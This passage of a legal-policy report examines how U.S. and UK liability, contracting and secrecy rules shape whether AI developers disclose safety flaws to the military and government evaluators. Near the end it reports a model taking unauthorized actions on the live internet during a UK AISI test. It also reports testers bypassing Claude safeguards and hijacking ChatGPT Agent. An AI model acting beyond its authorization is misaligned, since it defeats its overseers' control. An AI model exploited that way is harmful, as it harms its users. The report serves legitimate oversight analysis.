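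The developer must also have acted knowingly. The Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, and the government doesn't have to prove that the company meant to defraud it. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed, not on what a reasonable company might have believed. The 88 percent result is therefore damaging evidence. A developer that never ran the second test would have a better defense, unless it skipped the test because it feared the result. Ignorance therefore protects a developer less here than under the purely knowledge-based rule in the utility example.

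The falsehood must be material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay. The Court called this standard demanding in *Escobar*. The Army would have a strong case if it had rejected a rival's model for being only 90 percent accurate, and a weaker one if it regularly paid for models it knew fell short.

If the Army proves all this, the government recovers three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. If a model with 88 percent accuracy is worth $15 million, the loss is $5 million and the developer owes $15 million. If the model is useless to the Army, the loss could be the whole $20 million price, and the developer would owe $60 million. Penalties on four invoices would add little to either amount.

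Even if the Army never hears of the test, the engineer who ran it can sue on the government's behalf. The engineer would usually receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, or $2.25 million to $4.5 million of a $15 million recovery. The Act also forbids the company to retaliate against the engineer. Koesters and Lemons point out that claims about AI performance are difficult to verify, which makes it easier for insiders to raise a factual dispute over what the company promised and what it delivered.

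If the developer reports the result before its first invoice and the Army cuts the price to $15 million, the developer loses $5 million. If it says nothing, it keeps that $5 million but pays $15 million if someone exposes the result. Leaving aside legal fees and lost future business, silence is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. But the Army might cancel the contract instead. If that would cost the developer $9 million in profit, silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 60 percent. The Act therefore encourages disclosure most when the customer is likely to renegotiate.

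A developer that has already sent a false invoice has further reasons to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce triple damages to double if the company tells the officials who investigate false claims everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, before any case has begun, and cooperates fully. A standard clause in larger procurement contracts also requires the company to tell the agency's inspector general in writing when it has credible evidence that it violated the Act. If its managers knowingly fail to disclose this, the government can bar the company from contracts.

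### When the customer already knows

If the developer tells the Army about the 88 percent result before billing it, the Army will struggle to prove that the developer knowingly made a false claim. Lawyers call this the government knowledge defense. In *United States ex rel. Butler v. Hughes Helicopters* (1995), a former employee sued over tests of the Apache helicopter. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the manufacturer because it and the Army had shared information so completely during testing that no reasonable jury could find that the manufacturer had knowingly submitted false claims. If the Army pays in full after hearing about the result, the payment is also strong evidence, under *Escobar*, that the shortfall wasn't material.

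The defense can fail, because the Ninth Circuit had held four years earlier, in *United States ex rel. Hagood v. Sonoma County Water Agency*, that a claim can be fraudulent even if some officials know it is false. The developer should therefore give the full result to the officials responsible for the contract before it asks for payment. An informal remark to one officer, or a slide noting that "performance may vary", would do little to support the defense.

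Telling the Army later also doesn't undo a lie that won the contract. If the developer already had the 88 percent result when it wrote 95 percent in its proposal, a court could treat every invoice as false. Even an honest developer can owe damages for breach of contract unless the contracting officer agrees to relax the 95 percent requirement.

A developer that shares its results only with an evaluator gets little help from the defense and can create evidence against itself. Suppose it gives CAISI the 88 percent figure and keeps billing the Army for a model with 95 percent accuracy. Because CAISI doesn't manage the Army's contract, the disclosure does little to show that the Army knew about the lower figure, but it leaves a dated government record that the developer did. The developer can avoid this problem by also sending the result to the contracting officer. That makes sharing with CAISI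 much safer, but the Army could then cut the price or cancel the contract.

Many safety findings don't contradict anything the developer promised. If the Army's contract doesn't mention hacking, discovering that the model can help someone attack a utility doesn't make an invoice false, so the Act neither rewards nor punishes telling CAISI about it. A cautious developer can also promise less by advertising "high accuracy" instead of a number. McCarter & English expect agencies to respond by negotiating terms on error rates and limitations, as federal guidance encourages them to specify performance.

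### Confidentiality, data rights and classification

A developer may need permission to share a finding from military work. A standard Defense Department clause for sensitive projects bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract to anyone outside its organization without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause has no general exception for other government agencies, so a careful developer would ask before telling CAISI, and certainly before telling UK AISI. The contractor must normally ask at least 10 business days before the release, which is a long delay if the flaw is urgent.

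Classification restricts sharing further. If a model fails while analyzing secret images, the record of the failure may be secret too, in which case the developer can show it only to people with clearances and a need to know. That may exclude the developer's own safety researchers. But the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has someone produce for it. A developer that finds the same weakness independently, in tests on its commercial model, can usually report it freely. Reproducing a failure outside the classified system can therefore make it easier to share, if the developer can do so without using secrets.

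Data rights determine what the government can do with technical information it receives. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the department wants enough rights to maintain and upgrade AI systems with or without the original developer. It had learned from earlier weapons programs that without such rights it could depend on one supplier for decades. A detailed report of why a model fails might help a competitor repair or replace the model. The developer can limit this risk by negotiating the rights beforehand and marking the report as restricted, because the government may otherwise assume that it can use the report freely. The risk is therefore a weak reason to withhold a finding, though it does justify care in how the developer delivers it.

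Two other features of federal contracting could make a developer hesitate. Under the usual disputes clause, a contractor must keep working while it argues with the government, so a developer that decides its model is unsafe for a task can't simply stop. Agencies also record each contractor's performance in reports that officials consult before awarding later contracts. The public can't obtain these reports under FOIA, but the developer could still lose future work if admitting a problem led to a poor rating. A failure that the Army discovered itself would probably hurt the rating more.

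### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has drafted a clause with broader disclosure duties for AI suppliers, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (February 2026). It isn't clear that any contract includes the clause yet. The clause would apply when the military buys AI through GSA, but not to the Pentagon's own agreements.

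Under the draft, a contractor would have to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and send daily updates until it resolved the problem. It would have seven days to report a change to its service that materially weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful. On request, it would have to provide documents on matters such as known limitations and performance metrics. Whoever signs the contract would answer for the developer's compliance, so a reseller would have to obtain the information from the developer.

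The developer might still not have to disclose the vehicle-recognition result under any of the three duties. A low test score isn't a security incident, because the draft takes its definition of that term from a statute about threats to information systems. The seven-day rule wouldn't apply if the model had always been 88 percent accurate. The duty to provide documents covers "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", and the developer could argue that an internal test report is neither. The Army would have the best chance of learning the true figure by using its right to run its own tests on the deployed model at any time. It could keep those tests secret, so the developer couldn't train the model to pass them.

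The draft would protect developers by barring the government from disclosing their confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. But it would also make some findings harder to share. The government would own all prompts and outputs, and the developer couldn't use them to improve its models for other customers. If soldiers' prompts revealed a way around the model's safeguards, the developer might need permission to use those prompts to fix its commercial model or to show them to CAISI.

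### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer can punish a supplier by withdrawing its business, even if the supplier has broken no promise. The largest known example in AI began in the fall of 2025, when the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude.

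Anthropic based its position partly on what it knew about its models' weaknesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He argued that Claude couldn't yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until February 27 to accept the department's terms.

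Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He formalized the designation on March 3, under two statutes that let officials exclude risky suppliers from government systems.

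Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because each statute has its own route to review. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also held that the company didn't fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

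On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law refers to the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found that Anthropic was excluded for refusing the contract term, not for its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could use this reading against any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

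The designation under the second statute therefore remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

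The potential losses are far larger than in the vehicle-recognition example. Anthropic told the California court that, by its own estimates, the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts. The D.C. Circuit was skeptical of the harm to Anthropic's reputation because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion, but Judge Lin had attributed the limited damage to her earlier order blocking the measures. Even a small chance of such losses could outweigh the liability most developers would expect from a lawsuit over one finding.

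But the government didn't impose these measures because Anthropic reported a bad test result. The two courts disagreed about whether the government acted because of public criticism or because of the contract dispute, and a confidential report would have involved neither. Under the D.C. Circuit's account, a developer could have described the same weaknesses, accepted the "all lawful uses" term and kept its business. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a company may criticize the government but that the military needs certainty about its lawful use of an essential AI system.

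In one incident, the government came closer to punishing a private disclosure. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote in his memo supporting the designation that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later explained that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The government's record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or objected to the operation. If the executive doubted Claude's ability, officials treated a question about the model's reliability as a sign of hostility, and other developers might reasonably hesitate to ask such questions.

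The government's treatment of Mythos suggests the opposite. In April 2026, while the dispute was in court, Anthropic briefed senior officials on the new model's hacking capabilities before releasing it outside the company. White House officials then discussed working with Anthropic on it, and news reports said that the NSA had begun using it. The disclosure may have led to the later export controls on Mythos. Still, officials first responded by seeking access to the model, even though their department had called Anthropic a national security risk a month earlier.

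The D.C. Circuit's interpretation could still affect what developers tell customers about safeguards. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, a frank description of those refusals gives officials evidence for a designation. In a brief supporting a rehearing, 17 former national security officials argued that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer has less to fear from reporting that its model misidentifies vehicles, a defect the Army wants fixed, than from explaining that it trained the model to refuse a lawful order because the model isn't reliable enough to carry it out.

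## When a supplier is liable for a design the military approved

In most lawsuits over a dangerous product, evidence that the seller knew about the danger helps the person suing. A military supplier can sometimes use such evidence in its own defense, if it shows that the supplier warned the government before the government approved the design. This rule, the government contractor defense, gives suppliers a legal reason to tell the military about dangers they find. But it probably doesn't cover most of the general-purpose AI models that the military now buys, and it may not protect a supplier that warns only CAISI.

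### The helicopter hatch

The defense comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, under Virginia tort law. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, because water pressure could hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract required a hatch that opened outward. The father couldn't sue the Marines, because *Feres v. United States* (1950) bars suits against the government over injuries that arise from military service. A jury ruled for the father.

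The Court held 5–4 that federal law sometimes overrides state tort law in such cases. Congress lets people sue the government for many torts but not for officials' policy choices. Choosing a military design is a policy choice because it means weighing safety against cost and combat performance. If juries could make manufacturers pay for those choices, manufacturers would raise their prices or refuse to build what the military wanted.

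A supplier therefore escapes state liability for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, and the equipment must have conformed to them. The supplier must also have warned the government about any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government didn't. A jury decides whether the facts meet these conditions. The Court sent Boyle's case back because the appeals court might have decided that question itself.

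Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the majority opinion that the duty to warn was meant to prevent concealment. Without it, a supplier that reported a danger might lose the contract, while one that said nothing would keep both the contract and its protection from lawsuits. Officials would then choose designs without information they badly needed.

### What the government has to approve

Suppose a supplier builds an AI model that labels each vehicle on an Army gunner's screen as friendly or hostile. The Army's contract allows the model to mislabel at most one friendly vehicle in 1,000. During an exercise in heavy rain, the model labels an American vehicle as hostile, a crew fires on it, and a soldier dies. His family sues the supplier, arguing that it should have trained the model on more images taken in rain.

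The Army specified a result and let the supplier decide how to achieve it. *Boyle* used an air conditioner to illustrate why the defense fails in such a case, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) relied on the same example. If the government specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it, the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and a state rule that requires a safety feature. The supplier of the targeting model could likewise have added rainy images and still met the Army's error limit.

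The defense would be much stronger if the family sued over a choice the Army had made. For example, the model might label a vehicle hostile only when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more enemy vehicles but mislabels more friendly ones. If Army engineers compared the error rates and chose 80 percent instead of 95, a jury that faulted the threshold would be overruling a military judgment, as with the hatch. The Army could also approve the mix of training images or the type of camera.

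To get that kind of approval, a supplier has to show officials how the model works and where each option fails. The need for precise specifications therefore encourages disclosure, as does the supplier's duty to warn.

Developers of general-purpose models will often fail this part of the test. As the Supreme Court noted in *Hencely*, the defense generally doesn't apply to a stock product, because the government didn't choose its features. In a 1992 asbestos case, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the defense to goods similar to those readily available to commercial buyers. That court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Hegseth is pushing to get newly released models quickly, which means buying products designed for everyone. A version built for classified work might qualify, but only if the lawsuit concerned a feature that the government had specified.

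The defense can also depend on who the customer is. Lower courts disagree about whether it protects contractors that supply civilian agencies, according to LSU Law's summary of the defense. Wiley's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* reports that the Ninth Circuit has generally limited it to military equipment. A developer that sells a custom model to the Department of Homeland Security may therefore have no such defense in California, no matter how much it discloses.

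### Whether the model matches the specifications

An inspector can see whether a hatch opens outward, but can't as easily tell whether a model conforms to a specification that allows some errors. One fatal mistake doesn't prove that the targeting model exceeded the Army's error limit, because a model within the limit will still mislabel some friendly vehicles. But the supplier has to prove its defense, so it needs good test records.

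A small test is weak evidence that a model meets the Army's error limit. A model that makes five times as many errors as the Army allows would still make no mistakes on a test of 100 friendly vehicles about 61 percent of the time. If the supplier tests 3,000 vehicles and the model makes no mistakes, the evidence is much stronger, because a model with an error rate right at the limit would do this only about 5 percent of the time.

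The result also depends on the test conditions. Suppose the model mislabels one friendly vehicle in 2,000 in dry weather and one in 200 in rain, and that it rains during a tenth of its use. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.00095. That is just under the Army's limit of one in 1,000, but the error rate in rain is five times that limit. If the contract sets a separate limit for rain, the model doesn't conform and the supplier loses the defense. If the contract sets only an average, the model conforms, but the Army may never have considered its performance in rain.

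Updating a model after the Army approves it can also weaken the supplier's defense. If the supplier retrains the model to recognize a new enemy vehicle and this makes it worse in rain, the supplier can't easily argue that the Army chose that flaw. To keep the defense, it would need to have the Army review each significant update, along with test results that show what changed. This gives the supplier a continuing reason to share its findings, but it also delays fixes.

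The military can also approve a flawed design by continuing to buy it. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), the Second Circuit accepted the defense for an aircraft cable that the Air Force had reordered after learning of its problems. If the Army orders 500 more copies after learning about the errors in rain, the supplier has good evidence that the Army accepted the risk.

### When involvement in the design helps the supplier

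A supplier doesn't lose the defense by helping to design the equipment. In *Shaw v. Grumman Aerospace* (1985), the Eleventh Circuit had protected a supplier only if it played little or no part in the design, or if it warned the military about the risks and alternatives and the military clearly told it to proceed. Scalia rejected this rule in *Boyle*, partly because it would discourage contractors from taking part in design work.

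The supplier's liability depends on whether officials actually considered the feature that caused the harm. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), families sued over a submarine's diving chamber in which five Navy divers had died. The Fifth Circuit held that the Navy's signatures on the company's drawings weren't enough to protect the company, because an official who approves a design without reviewing it hasn't made a policy choice. The same year, the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the company in *Harduvel v. General Dynamics*, a case about the wiring of an F-16 fighter. The Air Force and the company had exchanged comments on the design throughout its development.

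A supplier that is deeply involved in the design has a stronger defense if it explains the alternatives to Army engineers and they choose among them. Its defense is weaker if it makes the important decisions alone and sends the Army a finished model to sign off on, or if it adds features the Army never asked for. Close work on the specifications for one system can also complicate a bid for a later one under the conflict-of-interest rules.

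AI suppliers may find it hard to show that the military really reviewed a design, even if they wanted it to. A structural engineer can check a drawing of a hatch, but few officials can examine a model and predict how it will behave. The Pentagon's operational testing office is less able to help since its staff was cut. A supplier might do better to give the Army a short comparison of two designs, with error rates for each, than 900 pages of documentation that nobody there can interpret.

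### A duty to report only known dangers

The duty to warn covers only what a supplier knows. In *Kerstetter v. Pacific Scientific* (2000), a suit over a pilot's harness, the Fifth Circuit held that the defense doesn't require a contractor to warn about defects it merely should have known about. A supplier that never tests its model in rain therefore has nothing to report, and may be better protected than one that tested, found the flaw and said nothing.

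Plaintiffs might use a sentence in *Hencely* to argue for a broader duty to warn. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, summarized the warning condition as covering the dangers that the specifications entailed, without mentioning what the supplier knew. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent quotes the original wording from *Boyle*, which covers only dangers the supplier knew about. The plaintiffs' argument seems weak, because the Court was summarizing *Boyle* and gave no sign of changing it.

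The defense requires suppliers to warn only of dangers they know about, a limit that made more sense for a helicopter in 1988 than it does for a large AI model. Marine Corps engineers who looked at the helicopter's hatch could work out what water pressure would do to it. The Army can't tell from a model's specifications that it confuses wet American vehicles with enemy ones, and the supplier has the training data and earlier versions that would reveal this. The Army therefore depends more on the supplier's tests, yet the defense doesn't require the supplier to run any.

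It is also unclear how specific a warning has to be. The Army would learn almost nothing from a statement that "performance may degrade in adverse conditions", since this is true of nearly every sensor. A supplier could also send thousands of test results and later claim that the 40 concerning rain were a warning. Scalia justified the duty as a way to give officials information they could use, so a court should prefer a warning that describes the failure, its frequency and possible fixes.

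Even if the defense defeats a claim about the model's design, the family might argue that the supplier should have put a warning in the gunner's manual. In *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (1995), the Sixth Circuit treated this as a separate claim. To defeat it, the supplier must show that the government made its own decision about which warnings to give the soldiers. A supplier that tells the Army about the rain should therefore propose wording for the manual, and ask for a written answer if the Army rejects it.

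### Whether telling CAISI counts

*Boyle* requires the supplier to warn "the United States", and CAISI is part of the United States government. A supplier that told only CAISI could argue that it had met this requirement. It could also argue that it did not need to give any further warning, because the government already knew.

Scalia's reasoning favors the family. He wanted the officials who choose a design to know its dangers, and CAISI doesn't choose targeting models for the Army. If the finding never left CAISI, the Army made its decision without the information that the duty to warn is meant to provide.

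No reported decision appears to address a warning to an AI evaluator, and the closest precedents are mixed. In asbestos cases, manufacturers of Navy equipment have relied on what the Navy's doctors knew, even though other naval offices bought the equipment. But the doctors and buyers were in the same service, whereas CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. In contract disputes, federal courts generally don't assume that one agency knows what another has learned unless the two have a meaningful connection.

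A supplier could try to show such a connection through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The argument would be fairly strong if an Army expert had joined the evaluation and read the finding. It would be weak if the supplier's agreement barred CAISI from passing the finding on. The confidentiality terms that make a developer comfortable talking to CAISI could therefore weaken its defense in a suit over a military system.

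The supplier can avoid the question by also sending the finding to the Army, or by authorizing CAISI in writing to forward it and asking CAISI to confirm that it did. The warning should reach the Army before it approves the design, since information that arrives later can't influence that decision.

### Three versions of a failure in rain

The targeting model shows how these rules could affect a supplier's choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fatal accident in rain has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cause $30 million in damages. Without the defense, the supplier's expected liability is $3 million. Suppose also that the Army approved the mix of training images, set only an average error limit, and received a model that met it. Whether the defense applies then depends on the duty to warn.

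In one version, the supplier tests the model in rain, finds the problem and tells the program office, which manages the purchase for the Army. The Army might pay for more training, forbid gunners to use the model in rain, or accept the risk because it would otherwise have no model. If it accepts the risk and a soldier dies, the supplier has a strong defense. But the Army might cancel the contract. If there is a 25 percent chance of this and the supplier expects another $8 million in profit from the contract, telling the program office costs it $2 million on average.

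Under *Boyle*, a supplier has a duty to warn, and one that stays silent loses the defense if the family can show that it knew. Without that duty, the supplier could have stayed silent and expected to lose nothing. If the family has an 80 percent chance of showing this from the supplier's test records, silence has an expected cost of $2.4 million, which is more than the cost of telling the Army. If the chance falls below two-thirds, silence is cheaper. The defense therefore encourages disclosure most when a supplier keeps good records and the Army is unlikely to cancel.

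In another version, the supplier tells only CAISI, and CAISI doesn't pass the finding on. The family can easily prove that the supplier knew, so the defense depends on whether a court accepts CAISI as a substitute for the Army. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the supplier's expected liability is 0.9 × $3 million, or $2.7 million, which is more than if it had told nobody. Telling only CAISI would be cheaper than telling nobody only if the chance exceeded 20 percent.

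A supplier that doesn't want the Army to know therefore has some reason not to tell CAISI either. CAISI could still make reporting worthwhile by helping to fix the model, which would reduce the chance of an accident. A supplier willing to tell the Army loses nothing under *Boyle* by telling CAISI too.

In the last version, the supplier never tests the model in rain, so it has no known danger to report and no bad result that could lead the Army to cancel. On the same assumptions, its expected cost is zero, compared with $2 million if it tests and tells the program office. The soldiers are no safer than if the supplier had hidden the flaw, and the Army loses any chance to fix it.

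However, relying on the defense is risky if the supplier hasn't tested the model. The family could argue that the Army never considered rain when it approved the training images, so there was no military decision to protect. With these numbers, the supplier gains from testing and telling the Army if the chance that a court would agree with the family exceeds two-thirds. Avoiding the test out of fear of the result could also count as knowledge in a False Claims Act suit.

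The Army can remove most of the reward for not testing by changing the contract. If the contract allows no more than one error in 1,000 in rain as well as in dry weather, a model that makes one error in 200 in rain doesn't conform, and the supplier loses the defense whether or not it knew about the errors. The supplier then has a strong reason to test. This works only for dangers the Army can think of in advance.

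### Contractors that follow the government's directions

Some developers provide a service to the military by having their own engineers operate a model for it. An older rule may protect these developers. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the government had hired a company to build dikes that redirected the Missouri River, which then washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable because the government had lawfully authorized the work and the company had only followed instructions.

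*Yearsley* doesn't include a duty to warn, so a developer that followed lawful instructions could in principle be protected even if it hadn't disclosed a danger it knew about. In practice, the developer would have trouble showing that the Army had directed it to operate a model in rain despite a flaw the Army didn't know about.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited the practical value of this protection in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026). GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado for the federal government. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued in 2014 on behalf of people held there. He challenged a policy that made detainees clean common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and another that paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that the government had authorized both policies. The trial judge found that the contract didn't require either policy and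 that GEO had developed them on its own, so the case would have to go to trial. GEO tried to appeal before the trial.

On February 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that the contractor couldn't appeal before trial. Justice Elena Kagan explained that an immunity frees a defendant from trial whether or not it broke the law, so a court has to decide on it early. *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully, and an appeals court can correct a mistake about that after the trial. Justice Alito reached the same result by asking whether an immediate appeal was needed to protect an important public interest.

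The ruling concerned *Yearsley*, but its reasoning probably applies to the government contractor defense as well. A supplier that loses its argument before trial would then have to defend the whole case before it could appeal. That would make lawsuits more expensive, even for suppliers that eventually win, and increase the pressure to settle. Menocal's suit was more than 11 years old when the Court ruled. A clear record of disclosure would also be more valuable, because a judge can still dismiss a case before trial if nobody disputes that the supplier warned the Army and the Army went ahead.

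### Injuries in combat

For years, several federal appeals courts gave military contractors broader protection in war zones. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families sued the companies that had built the Aegis air-defense system on an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The families alleged design defects, but the Ninth Circuit barred their claims because they arose from combat. Under that approach, a supplier of a targeting model could often win without showing that it had warned anyone.

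*Hencely* greatly narrowed this kind of protection. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the Fluor Corporation, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing 5 people and wounding 17. The blast permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The military had approved Nayeb for work despite knowing about his past Taliban involvement. But the Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible, because it had let him get tools he didn't need and walk around the base unescorted for nearly an hour.

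The Fourth Circuit had thrown out Hencely's suit because the attack happened during combat operations. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6 to 3. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what the lawsuit challenges. The military had asked Fluor to hire Afghans but hadn't told it to leave them unsupervised.

The same distinction could decide a case about AI. Suppose a supplier warns the Army that its targeting model fails in rain, and the Army accepts the model on the condition that the supplier's software turns it off in wet weather. The warning protects the supplier from liability for delivering a model with that flaw, but not for later mistakes. If the software doesn't turn the model off and a soldier dies, the supplier can't rely on the Army's acceptance of the risk, because it didn't do what the Army required.

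Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued in dissent that the Constitution reserves the conduct of war to the federal government. Fluor planned to blame the military for hiring Nayeb, so a jury might have to judge that decision. Lawyers could demand sensitive documents and question commanders. Contractors in the field would also have to weigh what the military needed against what a jury might think years later. Because the government is immune, a contractor could have to pay for the military's share of the harm as well as its own.

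In a lawsuit over a targeting model, the supplier's defense would depend on what it told the Army about the model's weaknesses and why the Army used it anyway, and both might be secret. The government can ask a court to exclude such evidence by invoking the state-secrets privilege. After a Patriot missile shot down a Navy jet over Iraq in 2003, the pilot's family sued Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer. The judge let the case proceed at first but later dismissed it to protect state secrets. A supplier may therefore escape liability in a combat case whether or not it disclosed the danger.

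The majority also left open how far its reasoning applies when soldiers use a defective product in combat. A supplier could argue that the military itself decided to fire, and even the majority might protect that decision. The family would reply that the military never decided to use a model that mislabels wet vehicles. Still, suppliers can no longer assume they will be shielded from liability because a product was used in combat, so they have more reason to tell the military what they know and to get its instructions in writing.

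Foreign victims have lost one way to sue military contractors. In 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had been detained at Abu Ghraib, after finding that the contractor CACI had conspired in their torture and mistreatment. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026, and an article published by Chambers read the ruling as requiring contractors to prove that the government had specifically authorized their conduct. But on August 28 the court withdrew that opinion and ordered the case dismissed (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, 2026), so the March ruling is no longer precedent.

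The Iraqis had sued CACI under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in federal court. In June the Supreme Court had ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts can't create new claims under that statute for violations of international norms, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains. The dismissal therefore had nothing to do with what CACI told the government. A foreign civilian injured by an AI system would now have to rely mainly on state or foreign tort law. In a suit under state law, the supplier could raise the government contractor defense, so its warnings to the military would matter again.

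British suppliers have less to gain from warning the military, because British law has no general equivalent of the government contractor defense. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer can escape strict liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, but a customer's specification usually isn't one. The revised European directive has a similar rule. But British families can sometimes sue the Ministry of Defence. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let relatives and survivors pursue claims over a 2003 incident in which one British tank fired on another. They alleged that the ministry had failed to provide equipment that would have helped crews recognize friendly vehicles. A supplier's earlier warning about a similar weakness might help families prove their case against the ministry, and the supplier could use it to argue that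 the ministry should pay a larger share of the damages.

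## What AI developers have disclosed to governments, and the reasons given for delay

The legal rules give developers a reason to withhold safety findings in some situations and to share them in others. It's harder to find out what developers actually do, because nobody outside a company can count the findings it never shared. If developers told governments about 20 incidents in a year, they might have had 20 or 200.

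The best evidence of deterrence would be a document or testimony in which someone at a company gives legal risk as the reason for withholding a finding. Lawyers' advice is usually privileged, so such evidence could exist without ever becoming public. A weaker sign would be a finding that a company knew about but withheld until a lawsuit, an employee or an outside researcher exposed it. Researchers could also find incidents independently and count how many the developer had already reported, though no such count appears to exist. If the developer had reported eight out of ten, they could guess that it reports about 80 percent of similar incidents.

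Delays are easier to observe than silence, but they have many possible causes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that lawyers are holding back a company's reports. Suppose also that a company whose lawyers were doing this would take a month to report an incident 60 percent of the time, while a company that was only checking its facts would do so 50 percent of the time. A month's delay should then raise the observer's estimate only from 33 to 37.5 percent.

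The timing of a delay also matters. Fear of liability can directly explain why a developer waits after discovering an incident, but it can explain a late discovery only if it made the developer reluctant to look. In the cases below, legal exposure counts as a documented cause if a record or statement links it to the developer's decision, and as a plausible cause if the developer faced a real legal risk and had time to weigh it. Otherwise, the explanation is unsupported.

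### What developers have given CAISI and UK AISI

Developers have let government testers find and publish unflattering results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The testers reported that they could routinely get around Sonnet's built-in safeguards with publicly known techniques.

OpenAI and Anthropic each described later work with the institutes in September 2025. CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Testers could take control about half the time by combining these vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking AI agents. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

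In these cases the testers told the developer about flaws, so the cases don't show whether developers volunteer flaws they found themselves. Anthropic, however, reported that the materials it gave the testers included "documented vulnerabilities" and details of how its safeguards worked. At least one developer has therefore done roughly what the utility developer in the earlier example was considering. But both companies chose which successes to describe, and both gain from looking cooperative.

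The sharing continued in 2026. Anthropic tested its Fable 5 model with the American government and received approval to release it, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). UK AISI tested Mythos 5 without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* recounts that the institute reported on August 4 that the model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic couldn't have kept that incident from the British government, because the government's own testers were running the model.

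The public sees much less than government testers do. When UK AISI published results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colors, so readers couldn't tell which company's model had done badly. CAISI stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 on White House instructions. The absence of a result from public reports is therefore poor evidence that a developer withheld something from the government.

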